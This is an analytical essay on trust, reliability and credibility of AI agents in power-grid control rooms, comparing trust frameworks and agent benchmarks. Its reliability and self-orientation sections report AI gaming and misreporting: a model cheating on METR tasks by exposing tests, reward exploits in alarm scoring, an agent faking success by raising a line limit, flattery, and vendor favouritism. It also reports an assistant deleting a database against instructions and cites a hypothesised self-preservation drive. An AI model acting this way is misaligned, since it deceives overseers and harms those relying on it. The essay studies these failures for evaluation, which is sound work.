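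Operators can also trust an agent too much. Everett and colleagues cite studies that found harmful over-trust when people made risky financial decisions and when they distinguished enemy combatants from civilians. In simulated flight tasks, people who received AI recommendations acted wrongly and failed to act more often than people who received none. The three criteria are qualities to increase, and they provide no way to tell when an operator trusts an agent too much. The competition's alarms partly make up for this, since they are meant to signal when the operator should trust the agent less.

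But calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good results either. The National Academies quote a 2021 paper by Chiou and Lee, which points out that calibration makes no difference when the person's and the machine's performance are highly correlated. Suppose an operator and an agent each handle 90 of 100 overloads correctly. If they fail on the same ten, she gains nothing by knowing exactly when to distrust the agent, because her own solution would fail too. If they fail on different overloads, perfect calibration would let her get all 100 right. The value of calibrated trust therefore depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which can't be measured by testing the agent alone.

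Chiou and Lee also argue that a person may be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than she would, because this frees her attention for something more important. An operator facing a major storm might sensibly leave a minor overload to an agent, even if she could handle it better herself. To decide whether to rely on the agent, she needs to judge her whole workload as well as the agent.

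### Trust as a relationship

In Chiou and Lee's account, trust develops through repeated interactions between a person and a machine. The outcome of each decision affects how the two interact next time. On this view, trust depends on the person, the machine and their situation, so one crew might trust an agent that another crew does not.

Their basic tool is the "situation structure", usually a two-by-two table of each side's choices and the results of every combination. Suppose an agent can warn the operator now or keep searching for a remedy, and she can study the problem or carry on with other work. If both want the grid to survive as cheaply as possible, they only need to coordinate their timing. A warning is wasted if she is too busy to study the problem, and her study is wasted if the agent is about to find the remedy anyway.

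Other situations require cooperation because the agent and the operator have different goals. An agent that minimises costs across the country might propose a change that uses up the last spare capacity in one operator's region, but she wants to keep that capacity in case another line fails. The National Academies warn that people may distrust an AI system in this position even though it performs well, because it acts on broader information than they can see. The operator needs some way to negotiate, since a better track record wouldn't settle the disagreement.

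That is why the National Academies recommend going beyond transparency to directability, meaning each side can influence the other's behaviour, and responsivity, meaning how well the machine adapts to the person and the situation. If an agent proposes using an operator's spare capacity, she can learn why from an explanation, but she needs directability to rule that out and get another plan. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, suggest something similar for GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. GridOptions already offers operators several plans, and the researchers propose letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's.

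Relational trust is the closest of these ideas to intimacy, and its subject is better defined. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include Marot, summarise intimacy as explaining incorrect actions, whereas the 2021 paper had linked such explanations to credibility. For relational trust, Chiou and Lee at least specify what to record: who can choose what, and how each choice affects the other side.

The account is harder to use before an agent goes into service, because there is no record of a relationship until people have worked with the agent. The National Academies also acknowledge that its basic model covers only two parties and leaves out how distrust spreads through reputation. In a control room, one operator's bad experience could easily affect how her colleagues treat the agent.

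### The objection that machines cannot be trusted

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, denies that trust in a machine is possible, which all these accounts assume. He was responding to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust AI systems themselves as well as their makers. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* makes the same case for medicine, arguing that AI systems can be reliable but cannot be trustworthy.

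Ryan accepts that a person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks trust also requires the possibility of betrayal and a certain kind of motive. The trusted party must either act out of goodwill and care that someone is counting on it, or have a commitment for which others can hold it responsible. Ryan argues that an AI system feels nothing and can't be held responsible, so people can only rely on it and would be disappointed, not betrayed, if it failed.

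Like Mayer and colleagues, Ryan thinks predictability is not enough for trust, but he distinguishes the two by motive. In an example he takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him but have no reason to trust him.

Ryan's practical worry is that calling a self-driving car trustworthy makes it easier for the manufacturer to escape responsibility for a crash caused by faulty software. The manufacturer could point to the car's autonomy, because calling the car trustworthy treats it as the party that let someone down. Ryan doesn't object to trusting the people or companies behind a system. He says that eBay users rely on the website and trust the company.

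Leyli-abadi and colleagues answer this objection in a framework from the AI4REALNET project, which covers power grids, railways and air traffic. They redefine "trustworthy" to mean that a system complies with specific ethical requirements, so the term no longer depends on an analogy with trust between people. They turn the European Commission's self-assessment questions for trustworthy AI into requirements for designers on matters such as human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. Each requirement should have a measure, and a regulatory officer assesses whether the final decisions comply.

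This redefinition makes the word usable but concedes most of Ryan's point. An agent that meets every requirement is compliant, and nobody needs to believe that it has goodwill. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite Ryan's article in support of the redefinition, which is odd because he concludes there that people should not view AI as trustworthy. The two positions are closer in practice, since requirements can address his worry about responsibility by naming the people who answer for the agent's failures. A certificate based on requirements that don't name anyone could make that problem worse. Everett and colleagues report a related criticism, that labels of this kind can help companies look responsible without making substantive commitments.

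Everett and colleagues also reply that even if trust in AI is a conceptual mistake, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That is a good reason to study operators' trust, but it doesn't show that the trust is justified, and Ryan could call it misplaced.

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, challenges the objection more directly. He argues that AI systems have "derived intentionality", meaning that their states are about things in the world because people designed the systems and use them for a purpose. He also suggests that we may be trusting an "AI ecosystem" that includes the developers and companies. The second idea is more convincing, because companies can make commitments and take the blame. But it brings him close to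 Ryan, who also allows trust in the people behind a system.

### How the accounts compare

The table sets each account against the three criteria. The matches are rough, since the accounts divide up the subject differently.

| Account | Reliability | Credibility | Intimacy | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three criteria (Marot and colleagues) | Consistent action and known limits | Explanations and selective alarms | A growing relationship that considers the operator's state | A limit on the operator's attention |
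| Ability, benevolence and integrity (Mayer and colleagues) | Ability, plus the consistency in integrity | The honesty in integrity | No direct match | Intentions towards the person who trusts |
| Performance, process and purpose (Lee and See) | Performance | Understanding of the process | No direct match | The designers' purpose, and a right amount of trust |
| Relational trust (Chiou and Lee) | One influence on trust | Information that each side can act on | Repeated dealings and responsivity | Conflicting goals and negotiation |
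| Reliance without trust (Ryan) | Grounds for reliance only | Not a separate condition | Impossible in the full sense, since a machine can't care | Responsibility of makers and users |
| Compliance with requirements (Leyli-abadi and colleagues) | Robustness and reliability | Transparency and stated uncertainty | Human oversight, but no need for a relationship | Assessment by a regulator |

### Whether an agent needs a self-orientation term

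The biggest omission from the three criteria is self-orientation, which the grid researchers dropped from the trust equation. It is the only term that would count against an agent that favoured one power station. Benevolence is roughly the opposite of self-orientation. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a paper on AI in benefits systems, defines it as good intentions aligned with the user's best interests. Purpose also leaves room for self-orientation, because an operator who asks what an agent is for can also ask whose interests it serves.

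The case for leaving out a selfishness term is strongest for a grid controller trained on a fixed reward. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues report in *Trust in AI* the view that honesty and benevolence matter less for AI because it has no intentions, and that trust in it depends heavily on how able people think it is. A controller has no career or bonus to protect, and its reward is a formula that engineers can read. If its proposals go against the operator's interests, either the reward is wrong or the agent is bad at earning it. Engineers can test for both faults, and a separate score for selfishness might count the same fault twice.

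The best reply is that a reward only approximates what the operator wants, so an agent can raise its reward by acting against her interests. The scoring in the 2021 competition allowed this. Suppose an agent raised an alarm 35 minutes ago and has no attention budget for another. It can earn up to 100 alarm points if the grid fails now, but it loses 200 if it keeps the grid running for two more hours and the grid then fails. After weighting, that difference is up to 90 points in the week's total. Two extra hours of operation, which the operator would much prefer, would usually add far less.

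The two best agents showed no sign of this trick, but they had little chance to learn it, because their actions came from an edition without alarms and their alarms came largely from rules. An agent that learned both from the score would have more opportunity to learn the trick.

Even so, a controller of this kind probably doesn't need a self-orientation score. It needs someone to check its reward for ways to exploit it. "Purpose" is the better word for this because it directs attention to the people who wrote the reward.

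A general-purpose agent, meaning software that can take on many tasks and discuss them with the operator, is harder to dismiss. An outside company usually builds it, and that vendor may have commercial reasons to influence what the agent recommends. The operator has no single formula to read. Reliability tests may not reveal such influence, since an agent can favour its vendor consistently, and some agents learn to pass a test without doing the task it is meant to check.

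Operators' impressions may not reveal it either. Everett and colleagues mention a preprint suggesting that people see "sycophantic" AI tools, which flatter or agree with them, as more intelligent and more moral. This is also a problem for Chen's proposal to build other people's esteem into an agent's reward, so that it learns to respond to trust as a person who values a good reputation does. An agent trained that way might become more dependable, or it might just learn to please the operator, who would have trouble telling which had happened.

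Chen also cites a hypothesis that many kinds of advanced AI system will develop drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. He treats these drives as something like a will, which helps his case that people can trust machines. They would also be a reason for distrust, because an agent's drive to acquire resources could conflict with the operator's interests. The hypothesis is contested, but a vendor's interest in selling something is enough to justify the self-interest term without it.

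Ryan's argument is the best case against using the term even here. The vendor, not the agent, wants the vendor to make money, and scoring the agent for selfishness draws attention away from the company that should answer for it. On this view, the right protections are contracts, audits and regulation. Measurement is also a problem, because if operators rated the agent's self-orientation, a friendlier interface might improve the rating without changing any recommendations.

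Testers could avoid both problems by measuring the agent's behaviour, without deciding whether it has a motive. They could give the agent 50 overloads in which two power stations offer remedies that are equally safe and cost the same, with one station owned by the vendor. If the agent chose the vendor's station about 25 times, there would be no sign of favouritism. If it chose that station 48 times, the operator would have good reason to distrust it. A general-purpose agent should be given a test of this kind as well as being judged on the three criteria, because it could do well on all three and still serve someone other than the operator.

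### Where the accounts disagree

If ability or performance means only the share of overloads that an agent handles correctly, it is the same as accuracy. Marot and colleagues also ask for consistency and known limits, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues for robustness, so it matters whether an operator can learn anything from reliability that she can't learn from accuracy. Integrity and process concern whether she can believe an agent's account of its reasons, confidence and limits.

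The accounts differ most over the role of the relationship between operator and agent. Chiou and Lee treat it as the source of trust, Marot and colleagues make it one of three conditions, and Ryan thinks a machine can't take part in a relationship of trust. Depending on the account, a researcher might measure what operators believe about an agent, how well their trust matches its performance, whether operators and the agent cooperate when their goals conflict, or whether the agent meets a written standard.

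## What reliability adds to accuracy

Suppose two agents each handle 90% of overloads correctly, so they would have about the same accuracy on a large test set. One is erratic and has a 10% chance of failing on any overload, whatever the conditions. The other is predictable and fails only when two lines at the same substation are out of service, which is true of one overload in ten. It always fails in those cases.

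The difference between the agents shows when the same overload recurs. If it comes up five times, the erratic agent has a 0.9⁵ chance, or about 59%, of handling it correctly every time. The predictable agent handles nine in ten overloads correctly all five times and the remaining one incorrectly all five times. An operator who has learned that the predictable agent fails when two lines are out can take over in those cases and leave the rest to the agent. She can't do this with the erratic agent, because every proposal carries the same 10% risk.

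If a simulator can show within seconds whether a proposal works, the erratic agent becomes the better choice. The operator can rerun it each time a proposal fails the check, and the chance of five failures in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Rerunning the predictable agent doesn't help, because it fails on the same overloads every time. Consistency therefore matters most where checking is slow or impossible, for example when a remedy depends on the wind over the next hour.

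### What an average hides

Engineers have a precise definition of reliability. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, summarise it, reliability is the chance that a system will do its job for a stated length of time, in stated conditions, without failing. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability of getting through a time t without one is

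R(t) = e^(−λt)

An agent that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has an 85% chance of getting through a week (168 hours) without failing. The winner of the 2021 grid competition survived 16 of its 24 weeks, so its one-week reliability against that opponent was about 67%.

The definition only works if people agree on what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it must work under. Rabanser and colleagues think none of this is settled for agents built on language models. Such an agent may get the right result in an unsafe way, and it can encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A grid controller is closer to the classical case, since a blackout is clearly a failure and engineers can list the outages the agent should withstand.

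One proposal for language-model agents is to measure four properties that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It includes at least one formula for measuring each.

Consistency over repeated runs is

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. The erratic agent has p = 0.9 on every overload and scores 0.64. The predictable agent has p = 1 or p = 0 and scores 1. So does an agent that fails every time, which means that this number is useful only next to the agent's accuracy.

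They also compare the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses from run to run. If an agent resolves the same overload in a different way each time, the outcome is consistent, but the operator has to study a new plan on every run. Marot and colleagues count that against an agent's reliability. Variety is desirable for other uses, such as brainstorming.

A stricter measure, pass^k, combines consistency with accuracy. It is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, then for that task

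pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, the chance that two runs picked from the five both succeeded is 6/10. Many benchmarks report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which goes up with k while pass^k goes down. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming agents for business software, leaves pass@k out because it rewards eventual success after retries, which isn't how its intended users work. For an operator with a fast simulator pass@k is the relevant figure. An operator who has to act on the first proposal needs pass^k.

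Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change that leaves the task itself the same, such as rewording the instructions or reordering the data:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1)

If the change takes an agent from 90% to 72%, its robustness is 0.8.

Predictability concerns whether anyone can tell a coming failure from a coming success. Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent for its confidence c in each result, between 0 and 1, and compare that with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

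predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The erratic agent's best option is to report 90% every time. This is correct on average and scores 0.91, but it doesn't help the operator choose which proposals to check. The predictable agent could report 100% on the overloads it will solve and 0% on the others, and score 1. Credibility concerns whether an operator can believe such reports in practice.

Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how bad the failures are. Replit's AI assistant, for instance, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an accuracy score would count that as one failed task. The formula is

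safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 10% of tasks scores 0.975. So does one that does something disastrous in 2.5% of tasks, and no operator would regard the two as equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere can't bury a rare disaster. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can bury one too.

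### Repeated runs of current agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, a simulation of an airline's customer service, agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

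They ran each task five times and, where the model allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in its output. They also reworded every instruction five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Every model had low consistency. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Most models recovered well when a tool failed, but several did much worse when somebody reworded the question, which is the opposite of what an operator used to conventional software would expect.

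The finding about overall reliability should be read with caution. The score gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness, but two of the three parts of robustness were already near their maximum and had little room to rise. Twenty-six tasks is also a small sample, and each benchmark used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The low consistency doesn't depend on how the overall score is calculated, and it also appears on other benchmarks.

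*SWE Atlas* (2026) tested coding agents three times on each task. Scores were two to three times lower when all three runs had to succeed than when one success was enough. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents instructions with parts missing or unclear. When the constraints were ambiguous, two models solved the same share of tasks at least once, but one was noticeably better at solving a task every time.

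*LOGIGEN* (2026) measured a model on retail customer service, with up to four runs per task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) came closer to testing what Marot and colleagues mean by reliability in similar situations. It used ten versions of each of 33 types of office task, changing the records and filters but keeping the operation the same.

| Benchmark | Agent | Easier measure | All runs succeed |
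|---|---|---|---|
| *AM-Bench* | GPT-Sol | 49.0% (at least one of three) | 25.5% |
| *AM-Bench* | GLM-5.3 | 49.0% (at least one of three) | 31.3% |
| *LOGIGEN* | LOGIGEN-32B | 81.6% (single run) | 56.1% (four of four) |
| *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* | Tool-use agents with four different models | 33–55% (at least one of ten versions) | 0% |

The LOGIGEN figures allow a rough check on whether real agents resemble the erratic agent or the predictable one. If every task carried the same risk of failure, the chance of four successes in a row would be 0.816⁴, or 44%. If the model always failed on the same tasks, it would stay at 81.6%. The actual figure is 56.1%, about a third of the way from the erratic case to the predictable one. Some tasks are consistently too hard for this model, but many of its failures look random.

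The newest models are inconsistent too, at least on hard tasks. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents had two runs at rebuilding each of 18 circuits by experimenting on its pins. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on five circuits and Claude Opus 5.5 on six. With guidance about what the circuit does, Astra rose to seven and Opus stayed at six, although the average gap between Opus's two scores shrank from 16.0 to 7.1 percentage points. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max also had small gaps, but only because both of their runs scored close to zero.

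High consistency is possible on narrower work. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), where agents must book the right games in six languages, GPT-5 scored 0.91 for succeeding on all three of three attempts. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' suggestion that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier. It is mildly encouraging for control rooms, where the goal and the permitted actions are well defined, although none of these tests involved a power grid.

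A single run is a poor basis for choosing an agent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models on answering questions and found that tests with one run per question would put the models in a different order 29.3% of the time. The models ranked in the same order by consistency on a second benchmark, which used coding tasks. This might mean that consistency is a stable property of a model, but two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. It would therefore be unwise for a buyer to skip measuring consistency again for a new job.

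### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures them by the length of task they can complete. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

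METR (2026) explained the calculation in a March post. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls with length, the horizon for any success rate p is

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the tasks the model can handle by a factor of about ten.

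Requiring a higher success rate can also change which agent looks better. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours, just over half of Opus 4.6's, but its 80% horizon is longer, at about 90 minutes. The uncertainty in the 80% horizons is large (27 to 170 minutes for Opus, 52 to 159 for Gemini), so the reversal may not be real. Still, one can't infer the order at 80% from the order at 50%.

Part of the tenfold gap comes from the choice of curve. Agents occasionally fail tasks that ought to be very easy, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, so the gap was closer to fourfold. Failures on easy tasks are among the most important things for an operator to know about an agent, because those are the tasks she is least likely to check.

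A control room would want a success rate far above 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number shouldn't be taken seriously because it comes from the part of the curve that fits worst. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. The lack of a trustworthy number at 99% is a problem for anyone who hopes to use these measurements for operational decisions.

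Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI agents, so extending an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For agents whose 80% horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in success rate could change the horizon substantially.

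The 80% horizon is also an average. It measures how accurate an agent is on tasks of a certain length, but not whether it would succeed twice on the same task. METR provides a breakdown for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. The horizon alone doesn't show how many tasks fall into each group.

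### When the agent cheats

All these figures depend on the tester being able to recognise a success. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests it would later face. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

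| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. The agent did the same things in all three rows, and only the definition of failure changed. Rabanser and colleagues describe this problem in applying the engineering definition of reliability to such agents.

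A grid agent could create the same ambiguity. If it cleared an overload by raising the line's recorded limit, a scoring program that checked only for overloads would record a success. The agent might do this every time and score perfectly for consistency. Repeated runs don't correct a wrong test, so someone has to examine how the agent succeeded.

METR has since published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. The commentator Naam makes a similar complaint about real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, saying that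 the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Both suggest that a horizon measured on tidy software tasks is probably too optimistic for messier work.

### How people respond to unreliable agents

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The category included made-up answers, inaccuracy and the effort of checking, so it doesn't separate reliability from accuracy. The finding does suggest that people mind having to check AI's answers.

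Chung and colleagues studied the effect on 30 teams, each made up of two people and two agents, who had to collect coloured blocks. The people looked for blocks of the right colour and told the agents to carry them to a drop zone. Each team completed ten trials. The agents were either both 100% reliable, one 100% and the other 50% reliable, or both 50% reliable. After every trial, the participants rated their trust in each teammate and in the team as a whole.

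Members of teams that finished faster tended to trust their team more. The two humans on these teams also gave more similar trust ratings, and communicated more effectively and in more similar ways. The agent's reliability could explain both the speed and the trust, since an agent that fails half the time slows the work down and gives people a good reason to distrust it. These results therefore don't show that trust made the teams faster.

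The agreement between the two people may matter more for control rooms, where several operators work with the same software. If one operator accepts an agent's proposals and her colleague overrides them, how the grid is run will depend on more than the agent's reliability. The mixed pairing is also realistic, since a control room could easily have one good agent and one poor one.

The experiment varied how often the agents failed, so it does not show whether people would cope better with an agent that failed just as often but in a recognisable pattern. The argument for valuing reliability over accuracy implies that they would. Another experiment could test this by comparing how operators cope with erratic and predictable agents of equal accuracy.

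### Whether enough accuracy settles the matter

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers need to consider reliability as well as accuracy because current agents are far from perfectly accurate. Improving accuracy alone would be enough only if it produced an agent that was right every time, since that agent would also be perfectly consistent and would have no failures whose distribution mattered.

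The objection is stronger than their reply suggests. At 90% accuracy, the predictable agent is 31 percentage points more likely than the erratic agent to succeed five times out of five. At 99% the difference is 4 points, and at 99.9% it is 0.4. For a handful of repeats, the distinction stops mattering well before accuracy reaches 100%.

There is also some evidence that accuracy and reliability rise together on long tasks. METR's original paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This is plausible because an agent can hardly become accurate on long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. For example, an agent that has a 95% chance of success at each step of a 20-step task, and can't recover from mistakes, completes the task 36% of the time. With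 a 99% chance at each step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

Suppose a control room faces 1,000 overloads a year. Even an agent that is 99.9% accurate will fail about once a year, and the operator needs to know when it will fail and how badly. She can prepare for a failure that always comes in a recognisable situation, but not for one that could come on any overload, and a single failure may black out a region. For this reason, the target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

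The objection also holds only if somebody has measured the agent's accuracy under the conditions it will face. An agent that is right on every case in fair weather may fail in the first big storm. Even if conditions don't change, very high accuracy is hard to establish. If an agent passed all 165 GAIA tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 18 failures a year in this control room.

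So the distinction between reliability and accuracy becomes less important as agents improve, but much more slowly for an operator of critical infrastructure than for someone who uses an agent to draft emails.

### When the agent hardly ever fails

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that moderate reliability may be enough for an assistant, because a person, whom they call a backstop, reviews its output before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, though not an acceptable autonomous system.

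In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reason to doubt that human operators are a dependable backstop for automation. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who get the hardest cases and lose the routine ones that kept their skills up. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

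This problem grows as the agent becomes more accurate, because operators get less practice at taking over. In the control room with 1,000 overloads a year, an agent with 90% accuracy leaves about 100 for people to handle, or 20 for each of the five operators. At 99.9% accuracy it leaves one a year, so each operator takes over about once every five years, and many will have less experience than that suggests because they joined recently.

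This doesn't mean operators would be better off with a worse agent, since nobody would accept 99 extra failures a year for the sake of practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that isn't feasible, train on a simulator. For example, a grid operator could solve some easy overloads herself and compare her remedies with the agent's. Simulator training is safer, but it can cover only the failures that somebody has thought of.

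Bainbridge's article is an argument based mainly on industrial plants and aircraft, not an experiment. It gives no threshold at which an agent becomes reliable enough to erode an operator's skill. Still, this erosion is plausible enough that it would be reckless to count on human review without checking that the reviewers can still do the job.

Even the predictable agent has this problem. It fails often enough to keep the operator in practice, but only on overloads with two lines out at the same substation. If the software goes down completely, she also has to handle the other nine tenths, which she may not have solved by hand for years.

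## Whether warnings and explanations make an agent credible

An operator who rarely has to take over from an agent needs it to show her when she should. The agent can report its confidence in a proposal, raise an alarm when she may have to take over, or explain its reasons for the proposal. For the overloaded line, it might report 80% confidence in the substation change, raise an alarm because a storm has cut a second line, or explain that the change sends power along a line with spare capacity.

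An agent's credibility depends on whether the operator can believe its messages. She can compare its alarms with failures and, once there are enough cases, its reported confidence with results. Explanations are harder to check because they can be wrong about the grid or about how the agent arrived at its proposal.

### Confidence that matches results

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, the agent should correctly handle 80% of the overloads for which it reports 80% confidence. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the reported confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and an agent that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25 regardless of its results. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier score from 1 to get predictability.

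Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on ten overloads and handles eight of them correctly. Its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If it had reported 95% on the same ten, its score would have been 0.18, only slightly worse. But an operator who saw 95% would have expected one failure in twenty, when the actual rate was one in five. A buyer should therefore look at the score and also group the agent's reports by confidence level and compare each group with its results.

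Good calibration on average can also hide bad calibration when it matters. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in every proposal and faces the same number of overloads each day. It is right 95% of the time on six calm days and 60% of the time on a stormy seventh. Its accuracy over the week is exactly 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but during the storm it fails four times as often as its stated confidence implies.

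Agents built on language models may do worse than this. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) cites studies in which models' reported confidence did not track their accuracy. People usually become less confident as a task gets harder, but some models become more confident. An operator would be better off with no confidence figure than with one that rises on the cases most likely to go wrong.

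Even good information about an agent's reliability may not change what people do. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's judgement of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of an aid for identifying combatants, by contrast, people who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than people who didn't. Less evidence exists on what happens when an agent's confidence scores are wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, note that few studies before theirs had compared calibrated with miscalibrated scores.

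### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm's detection rate is the share of failures it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that set it off. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them fail, and its alarm has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alarm catches 90 failures but also goes off for 495 of the 9,900 sound decisions, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

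False alarms are so common because sound decisions outnumber failures by 99 to 1. Catching all 100 failures would raise the share of real alarms only slightly, to 17%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

| Decisions that fail | Real alarms, with 5% false alarms | Real alarms, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% |

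If engineers cut an agent's failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 but leave the alarm's detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, its alarms become much less believable because a larger share of them are false.

An alarm that is usually false can still be informative. In the example, a decision with an alarm has a 15% chance of failing, while a decision without one has a chance of about 0.1%. But the operator can't see either number from the alarm alone. She finds that most alarms are false, and she may start to respond slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. If she ignores half the alarms, she will act on only 45 of the 100 failures, even though the alarm detects 90.

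An agent's credibility depends partly on warning selectively, because each alarm implies that a decision deserves the operator's attention, and she learns from experience how often that is true. The winner of the grid competition raised 16 or 17 alarms for each one that counted as a valid warning. An agent could make such alarms more believable by stating the risk, for example that about one in seven decisions like this one fails. That statement can be accurate even though nothing goes wrong six times out of seven. Whether the risk justifies an interruption depends on the stakes. A 15% risk of a regional blackout deserves ten minutes of study, but the same risk of a slightly expensive remedy probably doesn't.

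### The case for transparency

An explanation might show an operator what to look for, whereas an alarm only shows her where to look. Suppose an agent explains that its remedy relies on a particular line having spare capacity, and the operator knows that a maintenance crew is about to take that line out of service. She can reject the proposal for a good reason, which the agent's track record could not have given her. If she checks the explanation and it is correct, she has a better reason than habit to accept the proposal. This is the best argument for transparency, because the explanation makes her belief depend on whether this particular proposal is sound.

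People with experience of military command seem to want warnings and explanations from an autonomous teammate. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) asked 12 of them what would lead them to trust or distrust such a teammate. The most common theme was understanding how the agent makes decisions, including the data behind them and how its developers trained it. Two respondents wanted the agent to signal when a problem was outside its limits, and two mentioned a history of good performance. Respondents said that erratic or surprising actions, faulty information and bias would damage their trust.

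The respondents also rated possible features of an agent in a research simulator from 1 to 5. They gave an average of 4.25 to an agent that watches for conditions in which it is likely to fail and warns its teammates not to rely on it then. Regular updates on progress and changes of state averaged 4.67. One respondent also asked for an agent that limits both false alarms and misses, the two errors traded off in the table above.

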